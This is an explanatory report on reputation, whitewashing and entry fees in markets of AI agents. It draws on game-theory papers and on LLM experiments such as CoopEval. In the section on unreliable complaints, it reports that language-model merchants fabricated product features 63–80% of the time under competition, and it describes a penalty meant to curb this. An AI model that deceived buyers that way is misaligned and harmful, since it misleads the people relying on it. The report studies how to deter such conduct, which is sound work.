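CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares reputation with three alternatives. They tested six language models in a prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, and matched every model with every other. In the plain one-shot games, all of the models defected throughout, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The researchers then changed the games in four ways:

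- With repetition, the same agents meet again and remember what happened.
- With reputation, agents meet new partners each round and see the partner's past interactions, including information about whom that partner was dealing with.
- With mediation, an agent can let a trusted third party act for it, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- With contracts, agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

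Mediation and contracts could both work for the translation and data-cleaning agents. Suppose a mediator does careful work on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, but sends junk on an agent's behalf if only that agent delegates. An agent whose partner delegates then gets 1 by delegating too, and at most 0 by acting alone. A contract could instead require an agent that sends junk in return for careful work to pay its partner 2. Sending junk to a careful partner would then yield 0 instead of 2, while returning careful work would still yield 1.

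Tewolde and colleagues found contracts and mediation the most effective. Repetition also produced cooperation, but this fell sharply when partners varied, which is the situation reputation is meant to handle. Cooperation under the four mechanisms increased in a simulated population where models with higher payoffs became more common. The models' written reasons mostly concerned their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated out of self-interest.

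This result is less favourable to reputation than that of Zhu and colleagues. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Each ALIGN population ran on a single model, so every agent reasoned much like its partners, whereas CoopEval mixed models. ALIGN agents also read explicit judgements such as praise and criticism, while CoopEval agents had to interpret a history for themselves. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

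Contracts and mediation also have an advantage against whitewashing. They change what an agent gains from the present trade, so nobody has to recognise the agent later. But somebody has to enforce the payment or run the mediator.

### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

These records are all more or less accurate accounts of what an agent did, but a real marketplace often has only complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, and could advertise features it had not been shown. Any added feature the product lacked counted as a fabrication. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80% across models, even though the prompt told the merchants to be honest.

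The platform in this market observes only the complaint rate, never whether a listing is true. The rate includes complaints from misled buyers and mistaken complaints from satisfied ones. Each merchant has a score between 0 and 1. In every round, the score rises by a fixed share of its distance from 1 and then falls by a penalty.

A penalty proportional to complaints would hurt honest merchants. For example, if the penalty equals the complaint rate, 5% of an honest merchant's buyers complain by mistake and the score recovers by 10% of the gap each round, that merchant's score settles at only 0.5. Yang and colleagues propose a different rule, CARP:

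penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's score, and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ is slightly above the expected rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest merchant is normally not penalized. The term λr makes the penalty larger for merchants with high scores. In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. With these values, a complaint rate of 17.5% lowers a score of 1 by 0.46c and a score of 0.5 by 0.28c.

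Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely and so complain less often about the same amount of lying. The heavier penalty compensates for this. The platform cannot check the assumption from complaints alone, and they leave estimating the effect from audits to future work.

The penalty protects buyers even if a merchant keeps lying, because merchants with low scores make fewer sales. A second component, SPARC, is meant to change the merchants' behaviour. After a merchant's score falls, SPARC sends the merchant a short reminder to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what may have reduced them. The comparison group kept a high score whatever it did, so it never received the reminder.

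Merchants in the comparison group fabricated freely. In every model tested, those that faced the penalty and received the note fabricated much less. A placebo with the same timing indicated that extra reflection alone did not explain the change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were protecting their sales and not merely obeying an instruction. This is plausible, but stating the reputation rule in the prompt alone did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. The models apparently needed help to connect lost sales with their own lies. That help operates on the merchant's side, so an owner who profits from the lies could decline to install it.

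### Excluding a cheat and meeting it again

None of the set-ups described in these papers lets an agent abandon its record and return under a new name. The set-ups differ in how an agent can recover from a bad record under its existing name.

| Experiment | How a bad record can improve | Return under a new name |
|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | One approved action restores the label | No |
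| Lin and colleagues | Later signals join the earlier ones | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Later messages join a permanent log | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Opinions change with new dealings and gossip | None described |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Later conduct joins the visible history | None described |
| Yang and colleagues | The score recovers over time | No |

Experiments from 2025 or 2026 that let a language-model agent reset its reputation by changing its name are hard to find, and there may be none. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* comes fairly close, because some of its agents can leave their group or join another. But an agent's own record is tied to its individual identifier, not its group label, and the paper finds that individual reputation overrides the label where the model can keep track of that reputation. The evidence on artificial agents therefore concerns reputation with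 fixed names.

Zhu and colleagues tested a malicious entrant that always defected and never posted messages. In the donation game, DeepSeek agents in thinking mode donated to it 22% of the time and to each other every time, while Kimi agents never donated to it. Agents excluded the defector less reliably in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, where DeepSeek agents in non-thinking mode cooperated with it every time but with each other only 68% of the time.

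To exclude this entrant, the other agents have to report what it did, read the reports and act on them. If it comes back under a new name, the log contains nothing about it, so better gossip and reasoning can't help. The agents then have to decide how to treat a stranger that may be an honest newcomer or a cheat they have already excluded.

In the donation game, a lot could depend on that decision. The DeepSeek agents in thinking mode donated in every round, including the first ones, when nobody had a history. Suppose they treated later strangers the same way. Over 36 rounds, each agent gives and receives about four times, so an honest agent earns 4 × (5 − 1), or 16, before discounting. A defector that keeps its name might receive one donation before the first bad report and earn 5. If it could take a free new name after every defection, it could receive all four donations and earn 20, more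 than the honest agent.

Successful exclusion also makes a new name more valuable, because the excluded agent has more to regain. A test of renaming would need genuine newcomers to arrive during the game, along with cheats returning under new names. Agents that refused to deal with any stranger would keep out every returning cheat, but also every honest newcomer.

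## Why free renaming makes newcomers pay

A market that cannot tell honest strangers from returning cheats can let them all trade but treat them worse than established agents at first, instead of trusting or excluding them all. Friedman and Resnick show that when new names are free, a large market cannot do much better than this. They use the model described earlier, in which newcomers replace a share α of the agents each period, except that an agent may now take a new name for free at the start of any period.

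### What goes wrong when newcomers are trusted

The localized punishment strategy requires agents to do careful work for newcomers. If the data-cleaning agent takes a new name every night, it can send junk every day and escape punishment. It earns 2 a day, while an agent that follows the rule earns 1. If a tenth of the agents leave each day, an agent stays for ten days on average, so the cheat can expect 20 instead of 10. Every other agent can do the same, and cooperation breaks down.

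A harsher or longer punishment would not help, because it would fall on a name that nobody uses any more. The alternative is to punish everyone. In what Friedman and Resnick call the public grim trigger strategy, all agents do careful work until one sends junk, after which they all send junk forever. A cheat can't escape this by changing its name. It gains 1 in the period when it cheats and loses 1 in each later period that it stays, for an average total loss of (1−α)/α. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as α is at most 1/2, and newcomers are treated the same as everyone else.

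But the first mistake ends cooperation permanently. With 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, the market would almost certainly collapse in its first period. The long-run average payoff is 0, however rare the errors are. Friedman and Resnick also consider a forgiving version, based on Ellison's work, in which everyone goes back to careful work after a set number of periods. This version can survive very rare errors. But in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every period, so the agents would rarely cooperate and would have little to lose by cheating.

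### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is the "paying your dues" strategy, which rewards names with a good history so that giving one up means losing those rewards. Two newcomers do careful work for each other, and so do two veterans in good standing. When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer does careful work but receives junk with probability q as dues. In each period, a public random draw determines whether veterans may send newcomers junk, so others can tell permitted junk from cheating.

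Any agent that breaks the rule loses its good standing, and from then on it and its partners send each other junk. It would earn 0 in every period if it kept its name, so under the strategy it takes a new one and pays dues again as the penalty. Renaming is thus an ordinary part of this equilibrium.

The probability q has to be high enough to deter cheating. In a large population without errors, the calculation goes as follows:

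- An agent that sends junk when it should do careful work gains 1, whatever its partner does.
- If it is still in the market in the next period, which has probability 1−α, it comes back as a newcomer.
- With probability 1−α it then meets a veteran. If veterans are collecting dues, it gets −1, whereas two veterans would each have got 1. It loses 2.
- With probability α it meets another newcomer and gets 1. As a veteran, it could have collected dues from that newcomer and got 2. It loses 1.

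The expected loss on returning is q × [2(1−α) + α], or q(2−α). Since the agent returns only with probability 1−α, cheating does not pay if

(1−α)(2−α)q ≥ 1.

The smallest sufficient value is q = 1/((1−α)(2−α)). A newcomer that considers cheating in its first period faces the same condition, because it also gains 1 and has to start again. If α is above about 0.38, the formula gives a probability greater than 1. One period of dues then cannot deter cheating, even if veterans always collect, because agents leave too quickly.

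Each delivery of junk lowers the group's total payoff by 1. Veterans make up a share 1−α of the agents. Each meets a newcomer with probability α and then sends junk with probability q. The share of agents that send junk is therefore α(1−α)q, which simplifies to α/(2−α), and the average payoff is 1−α/(2−α). The table gives three examples. Under full cooperation, both payoffs would be 1.

| Turnover α | Average stay | Probability of dues q | Newcomer's expected payoff in its first period | Average payoff per period |
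|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 0.51 | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 0.58 | −0.053 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 0.69 | −0.111 | 0.889 |

Errors raise the dues slightly. With α at 0.1 and a 1% error rate, q rises from 0.585 to 0.600, and the average payoff falls to about 0.93. Friedman and Resnick prove that the strategy remains an equilibrium for turnover below 30% and error rates below 10%, provided there are more than 11 agents and the required q is at most 1.

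Veterans in this equilibrium mistreat newcomers even though everyone knows that nobody cheats deliberately. In a market of 1,000 agents with α at 0.1 and a 1% error rate, about 100 genuine newcomers arrive each period, along with about nine veterans that made a mistake and had to start again. All of them pay dues, although more than nine in ten have done nothing wrong. The market would lose almost nothing if veterans could impose dues only on the nine, but they can't distinguish those nine from the genuine newcomers.

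#### What dues look like in practice

Newcomers to real markets may have to accept worse terms, but they rarely have to do good work for a worthless return. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once, and new sellers who had to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would reciprocate. A new translation agent might have to deliver before being paid, or charge less for its first jobs.

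A lower price wastes less than bad work does, because the client gains what the newcomer gives up. In the model, dues take the form of bad work, and a newcomer loses 2 for every 1 that a veteran gains. The figures in the table depend on this assumption, and a market where agents can pay each other might lose less.

Suspicion can also do more harm than it does in the model, where every newcomer stays and puts up with being distrusted. Friedman and Resnick recount a case from an online support group for parents of premature babies, where somebody posing as a 15-year-old girl deceived about 400 members for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting, the group began checking that members were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers.

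### Replacing agents often

An agent that pays dues when it arrives can later collect dues from others. At α = 0.1, it loses about 1.05 on average in its first period compared with full cooperation, and gets back about 0.53 over the rest of its stay. The net loss is 1/(2−α), or about 0.53. It rises only slightly with turnover, from 0.50 at α = 0.01 to 0.56 at α = 0.2. The average payoff falls much more as turnover rises, because newcomers arrive and pay dues more often and each agent has fewer periods to recover them.

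This matters for artificial agents because their owners may replace them often for ordinary reasons. Suppose an owner stays in the market permanently, but each of its agents has a chance α of being retired in any period, and every replacement starts under a new name. The condition for deterring cheating is the same as before, because α is again the chance that a good name will be useless in the next period. The average payoff is also the same, but the owner now pays dues repeatedly. Over 100 periods, an owner whose agents last 100 periods on average loses about 0.5, and one whose agents last five periods loses about 11.

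The owner can avoid most of this by running each new model under the old name, so dues on new names give even honest owners a reason to make the silent replacements described earlier.

### Why no other arrangement does much better

Mistreating every newcomer is close to the best possible arrangement, even though the agents can see the entire public history and could follow much more elaborate rules. For example, they could waive dues in any period that follows one without a violation. This is an equilibrium and improves on ordinary dues, but a large market almost never has a period without an error, so newcomers would hardly ever benefit.

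Friedman and Resnick's main theorem extends this to every possible rule. For any turnover below 30% and average payoff above 1−α/(2−α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff once errors are rare enough and the population is large enough relative to the error rate. The proof depends on two ideas.

#### Veterans must do better than newcomers

An agent can always cheat and come back as a newcomer. To prevent this, being a veteran must be worth at least 1/(1−α) more than being a newcomer over the rest of the agent's stay, or about 1.11 when α = 0.1.

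This requirement can't be avoided by usually treating newcomers well and threatening to treat them all worse in the period after an agent cheats. Friedman and Resnick show that such a threat can work on only a small fraction of agents. With 10,000 agents and a 1% error rate, a typical period has about 100 errors, and the number commonly varies by ten or so in either direction. If treatment of newcomers depends on the number of violations, one more violation makes almost no difference to how a returning cheat can expect to be treated. A rule could single out one agent and threaten a collapse if that agent misbehaves, but it can't do this for a substantial share of the population, because errors within that share would constantly trigger the threat.

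The number of new names could also expose cheats. If exactly 100 newcomers arrived each period, a count of 101 would reveal that an agent had renamed itself. Friedman and Resnick rule this out by letting each agent lose its name by accident with a small probability, so that the count varies even when nobody cheats.

#### Dues are the cheapest way to create the difference

Every delivery of junk costs the group 1, but its effect on the two kinds of agent depends on who sends it to whom.

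| Junk sent by | Junk received by | Change for veterans | Change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | Newcomer | +1 | −2 |
| Newcomer | Newcomer | 0 | −1 |
| Veteran | Veteran | −1 | 0 |
| Newcomer | Veteran | −2 | +1 |

Junk sent by a veteran to a newcomer raises the veterans' payoff and lowers the newcomers', so it widens the gap between them most for the same total loss. If veterans send newcomers just enough junk to deter cheating, the group loses α/(2−α), the same as under "paying your dues." The proof shows that the bound also holds for rules that require newcomers to send junk, which removes their temptation to cheat in the first period.

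#### The bound applies to large markets

The theorem first lets the population grow without bound, then lets errors become rare. Friedman and Resnick call the resulting best payoff the stable value, which is 1 when names are fixed and 1−α/(2−α) when renaming is free. The result depends on the expected number of errors per period, which must be large enough to hide one agent's misconduct among the others' mistakes.

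A small group of reliable agents can rarely need to impose dues on newcomers. Twenty agents that each make one error in 10,000 actions will together make about one every 500 periods. If they impose dues only after a period with a violation, they will welcome newcomers without dues about 99.8% of the time. A closed group of agents run by a few companies might be this small and reliable, but an open registry with thousands of agents would not.

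*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) reaches a result that looks much more optimistic than the theorem. It studies members of two communities who see only the outcomes of their own trades and can give any name they like before each one. If the players are patient enough, they can still sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. The two results can be consistent because Deb increases patience in a given community, whereas Friedman and Resnick let the population grow while errors continue.

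### Starting small with a new partner

In Friedman and Resnick's model, starting newcomers on small jobs and moving them to larger ones is more wasteful than having them accept bad treatment, though it seems kinder. Suppose newcomers are rare, so that a returning cheat nearly always meets a veteran, and it has to lose about 1 to be deterred. If newcomers accept bad treatment as their dues, veterans send them junk half the time. The newcomer loses 1 on average and the veteran gains 1/2, for a combined loss of 1/2. If they instead put off one full-sized trade, or make two trades at half the usual stakes, each loses 1, for a combined loss of 2. The total is four times as large because the veteran loses along with the newcomer.

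Starting small makes more sense in a market without public records. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) models strangers who meet at random, know nothing about each other's past, and can stay together for as long as both want. A cheat can leave and find a new partner who has never heard of it, much as a renamed agent can. Partners begin with a testing phase and cooperate if it goes well.

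Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, explain why the start of a relationship has to be less rewarding than what follows. If every relationship began with full cooperation, a cheat would lose nothing by leaving. Partners want their new relationship to be as valuable as possible, but a cheat who walks out gets that same value by starting again with someone else.

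With the running payoffs and a discount factor β of 0.9, permanent full cooperation is worth 10. If partners can choose any stakes between 0 and the full amount, and the payoffs from cooperating and cheating scale with the stakes, Ghosh and Ray's formulas give an efficient path with no trade in the first period, trade at about 88% of full stakes in the second, and full stakes from then on. A new relationship is then worth about 8.89. An agent that cheats at full stakes gains 1 immediately, but from the next period it has a new relationship worth 8.89 instead of one worth 10. Discounted by one period, the loss is 0.9 × 1.11, or 1, which is just enough to deter cheating.

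A newcomer that pays dues at α = 0.1, and so also has a 90% chance of remaining in the next period, can expect a total of about 9.47. This is only roughly comparable with 8.89, because one market has public records and the other has none. But part of the difference arises because nobody receives what new partners give up by starting small.

#### Why partners would want to skip the slow start

Any two new partners would be better off if they cooperated fully from the first day while everyone else kept the slow start. A partner who cheated would still face a slow start with someone new, so the pair would be safe. But if every pair did this, no relationship would start slowly, and cooperation would collapse.

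Kranton's *The formation of cooperative relationships* (1996) finds the same problem. The newcomers' "bond" is a lower payoff at the start, which two new partners may prefer to skip. They lose the incentive to skip it if each is sufficiently unsure how much the other cares about the future.

Ghosh and Ray's solution also relies on uncertainty. Suppose some strangers are impatient and always cheat. A patient agent then has its own reason to start small, to find out what kind of partner it has before risking much. The impatient agents also make leaving less attractive, because an agent that leaves may meet several cheats before finding another reliable partner. So cooperation is possible only if there are enough cheats. In a simple version of the model with the running payoffs, patient agents must make up less than half of the strangers. If there were more, a patient agent could do better by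 cheating one stranger after another.

Dues are less vulnerable to this kind of private agreement. A veteran gets 2 by collecting dues and 1 by waiving them, so it has no reason to waive them for a newcomer that offers only careful work in return.

Starting small lets an agent learn about a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's comparison leaves out this advantage because all agents in their model are alike. Ghosh and Ray give the example of lenders that offer a new borrower a small "testing loan". A client could likewise give an untested data-cleaning agent a small file, and learning about the agent's competence might be worth the delay.

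People also seem able to learn to start small without help. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), players chose how to divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They learned to put less at stake in the first round, which was the most profitable choice, and this raised payoffs more when they chose it than when the experimenters imposed it. Each game had only two rounds, so the experiment does not show whether people would keep a slow start to deter cheats from moving on to new partners.

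### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

#### A complete public history

The "paying your dues" strategy doesn't use most of the history that Friedman and Resnick make public. An agent needs to know only whether its partner's name is new and, if not, whether the partner is in good standing. Someone still has to work out that standing correctly. A platform that relied on ratings would have to recognise that when a newcomer complains about a veteran, the veteran may have done only what the dues permit.

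The assumption that an agent must keep its whole record or drop all of it matters much more. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei lets agents delete individual entries instead. If these agents live long enough, they almost never cooperate in any equilibrium. Longer lives have the opposite effect in Friedman and Resnick's model, where lower turnover brings the average payoff closer to 1.

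An agent can always delete whatever today's trade added and keep yesterday's record. Its prospects therefore never get worse, and the only way to motivate careful work is to improve them each time. With the running payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent's future can never be worth more than 20, which is what it would get by cheating a careful partner in every period. Careful work lowers today's payoff by 1, so it has to raise the value of the agent's future by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. There is room for at most 18 such increases, so even an agent that traded every day for ten years would do careful work at most about 18 times on average.

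Renaming helps an agent less than hiding only its bad entries would, because renaming erases the good entries too. An agent that carries its own references and chooses which to show is in the position Pei describes, even if it never changes its name. Dues for newcomers can't solve that problem, because the agent never has to become a newcomer.

#### Free names and random partners

If an agent already loses something by taking a new name, such as its regular customers, veterans can impose lower dues and still deter cheating. An entry fee could replace dues altogether.

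Random pairing also matters because it ensures that an agent has to deal with strangers, and pay dues to them, before it becomes a veteran. Where agents choose their partners, an owner with two accounts can have them trade with each other until both have a history. The owner could then cheat under one name and carry on under the other without paying any dues to outsiders. The rings of related reviewers that Xiong and colleagues found on ERC-8004 suggest that this would not be difficult. For dues to work in such a market, the platform would have to discount histories built among related accounts.

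#### Departures that nobody can foresee

Even with dues, the model must assume that agents don't know when they will leave. An agent in its last period has already met its dues and cannot get them back by behaving well. If every departing agent knew its last period and cheated in it, at α = 0.1 a tenth of all agents would deliberately send junk in each period, in addition to the dues.

Friedman and Resnick mention a possible remedy from Tadelis (2000). An owner who can privately sell a name when leaving has a reason to keep its record good until then. But the buyer acquires a record that someone else earned.

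#### Identical agents

When agents differ, a single level of dues can be too high for some and too low for others. An owner that needs only one job done would stay away at α = 0.1, because its expected first-period payoff is −0.053. It would have done careful work, and both it and its partner would have gained from the trade.

Suppose an agent gains 2 from cheating instead of 1. Even if veterans collected dues from every newcomer they met, the agent would lose 2 on returning as a newcomer, either by paying dues to a veteran or by missing the chance to collect them from another newcomer. It has a 90% chance of being there to bear this loss, so the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the gain from cheating. Making dues last several periods might deter it, but would drive away more of the honest agents that expect to stay only briefly.

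## Starting scores and entry fees as the price of a new name

Any platform that publishes scores has to choose a starting score for new names. On an open registry such as ERC-8004's, whoever interprets the feedback decides how to score an empty record. The higher the starting score, the more an agent with a bad record gains by renaming itself.

*Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) treats the starting score as a setting for the operator to choose. In its model, each agent requests a service from another agent every period and receives one request. Providing a service lowers the provider's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. The recipient reports what the provider did. If the reported action follows the community's rule, the provider's score rises by one step, up to a maximum. Otherwise it drops to 0. A report is wrong with probability ε, and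 a share α of the agents leaves each period.

An agent has no reason to whitewash if

value of the starting score − value of its current score ≤ cost of a new name.

The value of a score is the total an agent with that score can expect to earn from then on, with later earnings discounted. The condition has to hold for every score an agent might want to drop.

In the simplest case, there are two scores, 0 and 1, and agents serve partners with a 1 and refuse partners with a 0. Zhang and colleagues mostly use b = 10, c = 1, α = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and a discount factor β of 0.8. An agent with a 0 misses one service worth 10, and after that it has the same prospects as everyone else. If newcomers start at 1, the fee for a new name must therefore be at least 10 to stop agents from renaming, whereas no fee is needed if newcomers start at 0.

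Starting newcomers at 0 also lowers payoffs. Even when everyone follows the rule, 18% of agents have a 0 in any period because of a mistaken report. The low start adds another 10%, and the average payoff falls from 7.38 to 6.48, compared with 9 under full cooperation. This drop equals α(b − c), so it would be 0.09 with turnover of 1% and 4.5 with turnover of 50%.

Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, similarly find that penalising all newcomers significantly harms the system only when turnover is high. They use a different model, in which users vary in their willingness to contribute and each decides whether contributing is worth the current burden.

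Zhang and colleagues also calculate the best starting score when there are four possible scores. It rises or stays the same as new names cost more, and falls or stays the same as providing a service costs more. Costly services make refusing more tempting, so the community needs a wider gap between good and bad scores, which also makes renaming more attractive. In one comparison, the best starting score fell from the top score to the bottom one as the service cost rose. If a new name costs enough, the operator can ignore whitewashing. With the values above, no rule could make renaming worthwhile once a name cost about 26, nearly three times what an agent earns in a period of full cooperation.

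They state their condition for an agent that can rename itself only once. It should also cover repeated renaming, by a principle they use elsewhere in the paper: if an agent cannot gain from any single departure from a plan, it cannot gain from a series of departures.

An operator that only wants to deter bad service can charge less for a new name. Suppose newcomers start with a score of 1 and a new name costs 3. Agents with a score of 0 will buy one, since it restores a service worth 10. But an agent that refuses a request it should have met saves 1 and raises its chance of getting a 0 from 20% to 80%. With a factor of 0.72 to account for the delay and the chance that the agent leaves first, refusing adds 0.72 × 0.6 × 3, or about 1.30, to its expected spending on new names. This is more than the 1 it saves, so agents keep providing services, and those with a mistaken bad report can buy a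 new name and be served again.

### How many ratings a newcomer has to live down

A platform also chooses how much history to show, which affects how low a newcomer has to start. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) studies a market resembling eBay. Buyers see roughly how many of a seller's last N ratings were negative, and they bid less when more of them were. The winning bidder pays before the seller decides whether to make an effort.

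If sellers start with a clean profile and can take a new name for free, they always cheat, because they can drop a name after its first negative rating. Dellarocas proposes starting every seller with the worst possible profile, N negative ratings, so that nobody gains by taking a new name. He suggested that eBay consider starting new members with some negative ratings.

Starting newcomers with N negative ratings lowers their earnings least when N is 1. Suppose effort costs the seller 1, buyers would bid 2.15 for an item sure to be good, effort fails 1% of the time, cheating goes unnoticed 1% of the time, and the seller's discount factor is 0.999. To deter cheating, each negative rating must then lower the seller's future earnings by about 1.02. A newcomer with 30 negative ratings starts 30.6 behind a seller with a clean profile, while a newcomer with one starts 1.02 behind. Even the larger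 loss is under 3% of the roughly 1,118 that a seller with a clean profile can expect in total. Dellarocas proves that when names are free, no system that publishes more of the ratings history can do better than one that shows only the latest rating.

Newcomers pay for a new name by selling at a lower price. In this equilibrium, buyers bid about 1.11 for an item from a seller whose latest rating is negative, instead of 2.13. The lower bid is justified because such a seller makes an effort only about 52% of the time. Newcomers are inherently no different from other sellers, but they behave worse because the platform starts them with a negative rating.

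Missing ratings make a newcomer's start harsher. Dellarocas finds that a platform does best to count silence as a positive rating. If half the dissatisfied buyers say nothing, each negative rating must penalize the seller twice as heavily, and a newcomer with one negative rating starts about 2.04 behind.

Dellarocas's argument for showing a single rating assumes that buyers already know what sellers can do and need only to keep them honest. He leaves sellers of unknown ability to later work. AI agents probably differ a good deal in competence, and a client can't learn much about an agent's competence from one rating. A market for agents might therefore have to show more history and accept a larger penalty for newcomers.

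### Adjusting to how recent strangers behaved

A fixed starting score is just as harsh on newcomers when few of them are returning cheats as when many are. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) propose basing the treatment of strangers on how earlier strangers behaved.

In their simulated file-sharing network, the member that receives a download gains 7 and the member that supplies it loses 1. Members can refuse a request by ignoring it, and the requester can't tell who did, so no one can keep a record of refusals. Members judge each other by generosity, the number of files a member has supplied divided by the number it has downloaded. A member that has supplied four files and downloaded ten has a generosity of 0.4. When deciding whether to help, a member compares the requester's generosity with its own.

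A free rider's generosity score falls as it downloads, but it can take a new name and have no score. Members that follow the adaptive policy then decide whether to help it based on how previous strangers behaved. For example, if recent strangers supplied six files for every ten they took, members might help the next stranger 60% of the time. Feldman and colleagues report that the policy can nearly eliminate whitewashing without an entry fee or a central body that allocates identities.

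The payoffs suggest why moderate suspicion of strangers could be enough. In a network where everyone cooperates, a member earns 6 per round. A free rider that takes a new name before every request earns, on average, 7 multiplied by the chance that members help strangers, so it does worse than a cooperator if that chance is below 6/7, or about 86%. If supplying a file lowered the supplier's payoff by 4 instead of 1, the free rider would do worse only if members helped strangers less than 43% of the time.

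The simulations normally begin with 100 members, divided equally among those that always cooperate, those that always refuse and those that reciprocate. Members tend to switch to strategies that earn more. By default, each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of leaving and being replaced, so only about ten genuine newcomers arrive in 1,000 rounds. At that rate, treating newcomers with suspicion does little harm to honest ones.

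The adaptive policy could have a large effect in a busier market. When many strangers cheat, it ends up imposing something like dues on every stranger, and in a large network one cheat's conduct has little effect on those dues. Established agents can also use the policy to keep out competitors by sending in strangers that misbehave.

### Charging for entry

An entry fee lets agents treat newcomers as well as they treat veterans, because a cheat that renames itself has to pay the fee again. In Friedman and Resnick's model, an agent gains 1 by cheating and returns with probability 1−α. If α is 0.1, the expected payment for a new name is 0.9 times the fee, so the fee must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to cancel the gain from cheating.

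Friedman and Resnick suggest that the platform return the entry fees by dividing each period's fees equally among everyone who took part in the previous period, which wastes nothing if all agents are alike. A tenth of the agents are new each period, so each participant receives 0.11 per period, or 1.11 over an average stay of ten periods. Agents that behave well break even on average, and one that keeps renaming itself pays the others.

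But agents that stay longer do better. An agent that wants a single job pays 1.11, gets back 0.11 and gains 1 from the trade, so it breaks even. An agent that stays for 50 periods gets back about 5.56, five times what it paid. The payments also encourage agents to stay registered after their work is done.

The platform could avoid both problems by keeping the money or giving it to charity. Every agent then has to decide whether taking part is worth the fee, and Friedman and Resnick show that there may be no single fee that suits everyone. In their example, α is again 0.1, and some participants are so wealthy that money is worth only 0.01 as much to them as to the others. A wealthy participant could be a large AI laboratory, and one of the others could be a hobbyist who runs one translation agent in the same market. The hobbyist can earn at most 1 per period for an average of ten periods.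 Either gains 1 by cheating once.

| Entry fee | Most the hobbyist can gain from joining | Laboratory's expected loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8.89 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 111 | −101 | 1 |

Deterring the laboratory requires a fee of about 111, but the hobbyist won't pay more than 10. A fee of 9 would take nearly all the hobbyist's earnings without stopping the laboratory from repeatedly cheating and re-registering.

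A real laboratory may care about each dollar as much as a hobbyist does, but the same problem arises if its jobs are 100 times as large. It then gains 100 from cheating, so deterring it again requires a fee of 111. Friedman and Resnick note that differences in the payoffs themselves have this effect.

Friedman and Resnick say that price discrimination, which would mean charging the laboratory more, doesn't apply here. A platform that doesn't know who owns an agent can't tell whom to charge more, and the laboratory could register as a hobbyist. A deposit that grows with an agent's volume of business would at least not depend on what the owner claims to be.

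### Fees, waiting periods and bonds

An operator could also make newcomers wait before they trade, or require a bond, which is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. These measures burden different people, and a bond requires a different kind of judge to decide whether an agent has misbehaved.

| Policy | Who bears the cost | Who has to judge misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee that the platform keeps | All newcomers, and those who can't afford to join | Trading partners, who decide whether to keep dealing with a name |
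| Entry fee shared among participants | Agents that leave early | Trading partners |
| Waiting period | Newcomers and the partners they would have traded with | Trading partners |
| Forfeitable bond | Owners, who can't use the money meanwhile, and anyone wrongly penalised | An authority that can confiscate the bond |

Friedman and Resnick call a deliberately slow registration process wasteful. In their game, an agent that has to sit out slightly more than one period loses about 1.11, which is enough to deter cheating. But, as with starting small, its would-be partners lose trades too. Unlike a fixed fee, the loss from waiting grows with the size of an agent's jobs. If the laboratory's jobs are 100 times as large as the hobbyist's, it loses 100 times as much from the same wait, so one rule can deter both. However, an agent can serve the waiting periods for several names at once. The laboratory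 could register ten spare names today, keep trading under its current one and switch to a spare whenever it needed to. With a fee, it would at least have to pay for all ten.

A bond is easier on honest agents because they get it back. It also deters an agent that is about to leave the market, which a fee on new names can't do because an agent that doesn't return won't pay it again. If an authority catches every offence, a bond of 100 is therefore enough to deter the laboratory, whereas a fee would have to be 111. If the authority catches only half of offences, the bond has to be 200. The hobbyist still has to post the bond at the start, and even 100 is ten times what it can expect to earn.

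The authority's mistakes do more harm as the bond grows. If an honest hobbyist has a 1% chance each period of wrongly losing a bond of 100, its expected loss is 1 per period, as much as it earns from trading. Friedman and Resnick consider the need for an authority the main drawback of bonds, because many people on the internet distrust central authorities. A fee still requires someone to collect the money, but that person doesn't have to rule on disputes.

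This drawback is more serious for some kinds of work than for others. An authority could easily check whether the data-cleaning agent delivered a file on time and in the right format, so it would rarely confiscate a bond by mistake. It is much harder to judge whether the translation agent was careless or merely chose wording that the client disliked, so honest translators would risk losing a large bond.

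## When misconduct pays more than keeping a good reputation

In most of the models described so far, an agent gains the same amount by cheating whether it has a long record or none. In Friedman and Resnick's market, for example, veterans and newcomers both gain 1 by sending junk. But clients tend to give bigger jobs to agents with better reputations, and an agent that handles more money can steal more. Gatta and colleagues model this problem in *Tempting the Agent*, where an agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more. Either effect can outweigh the other.

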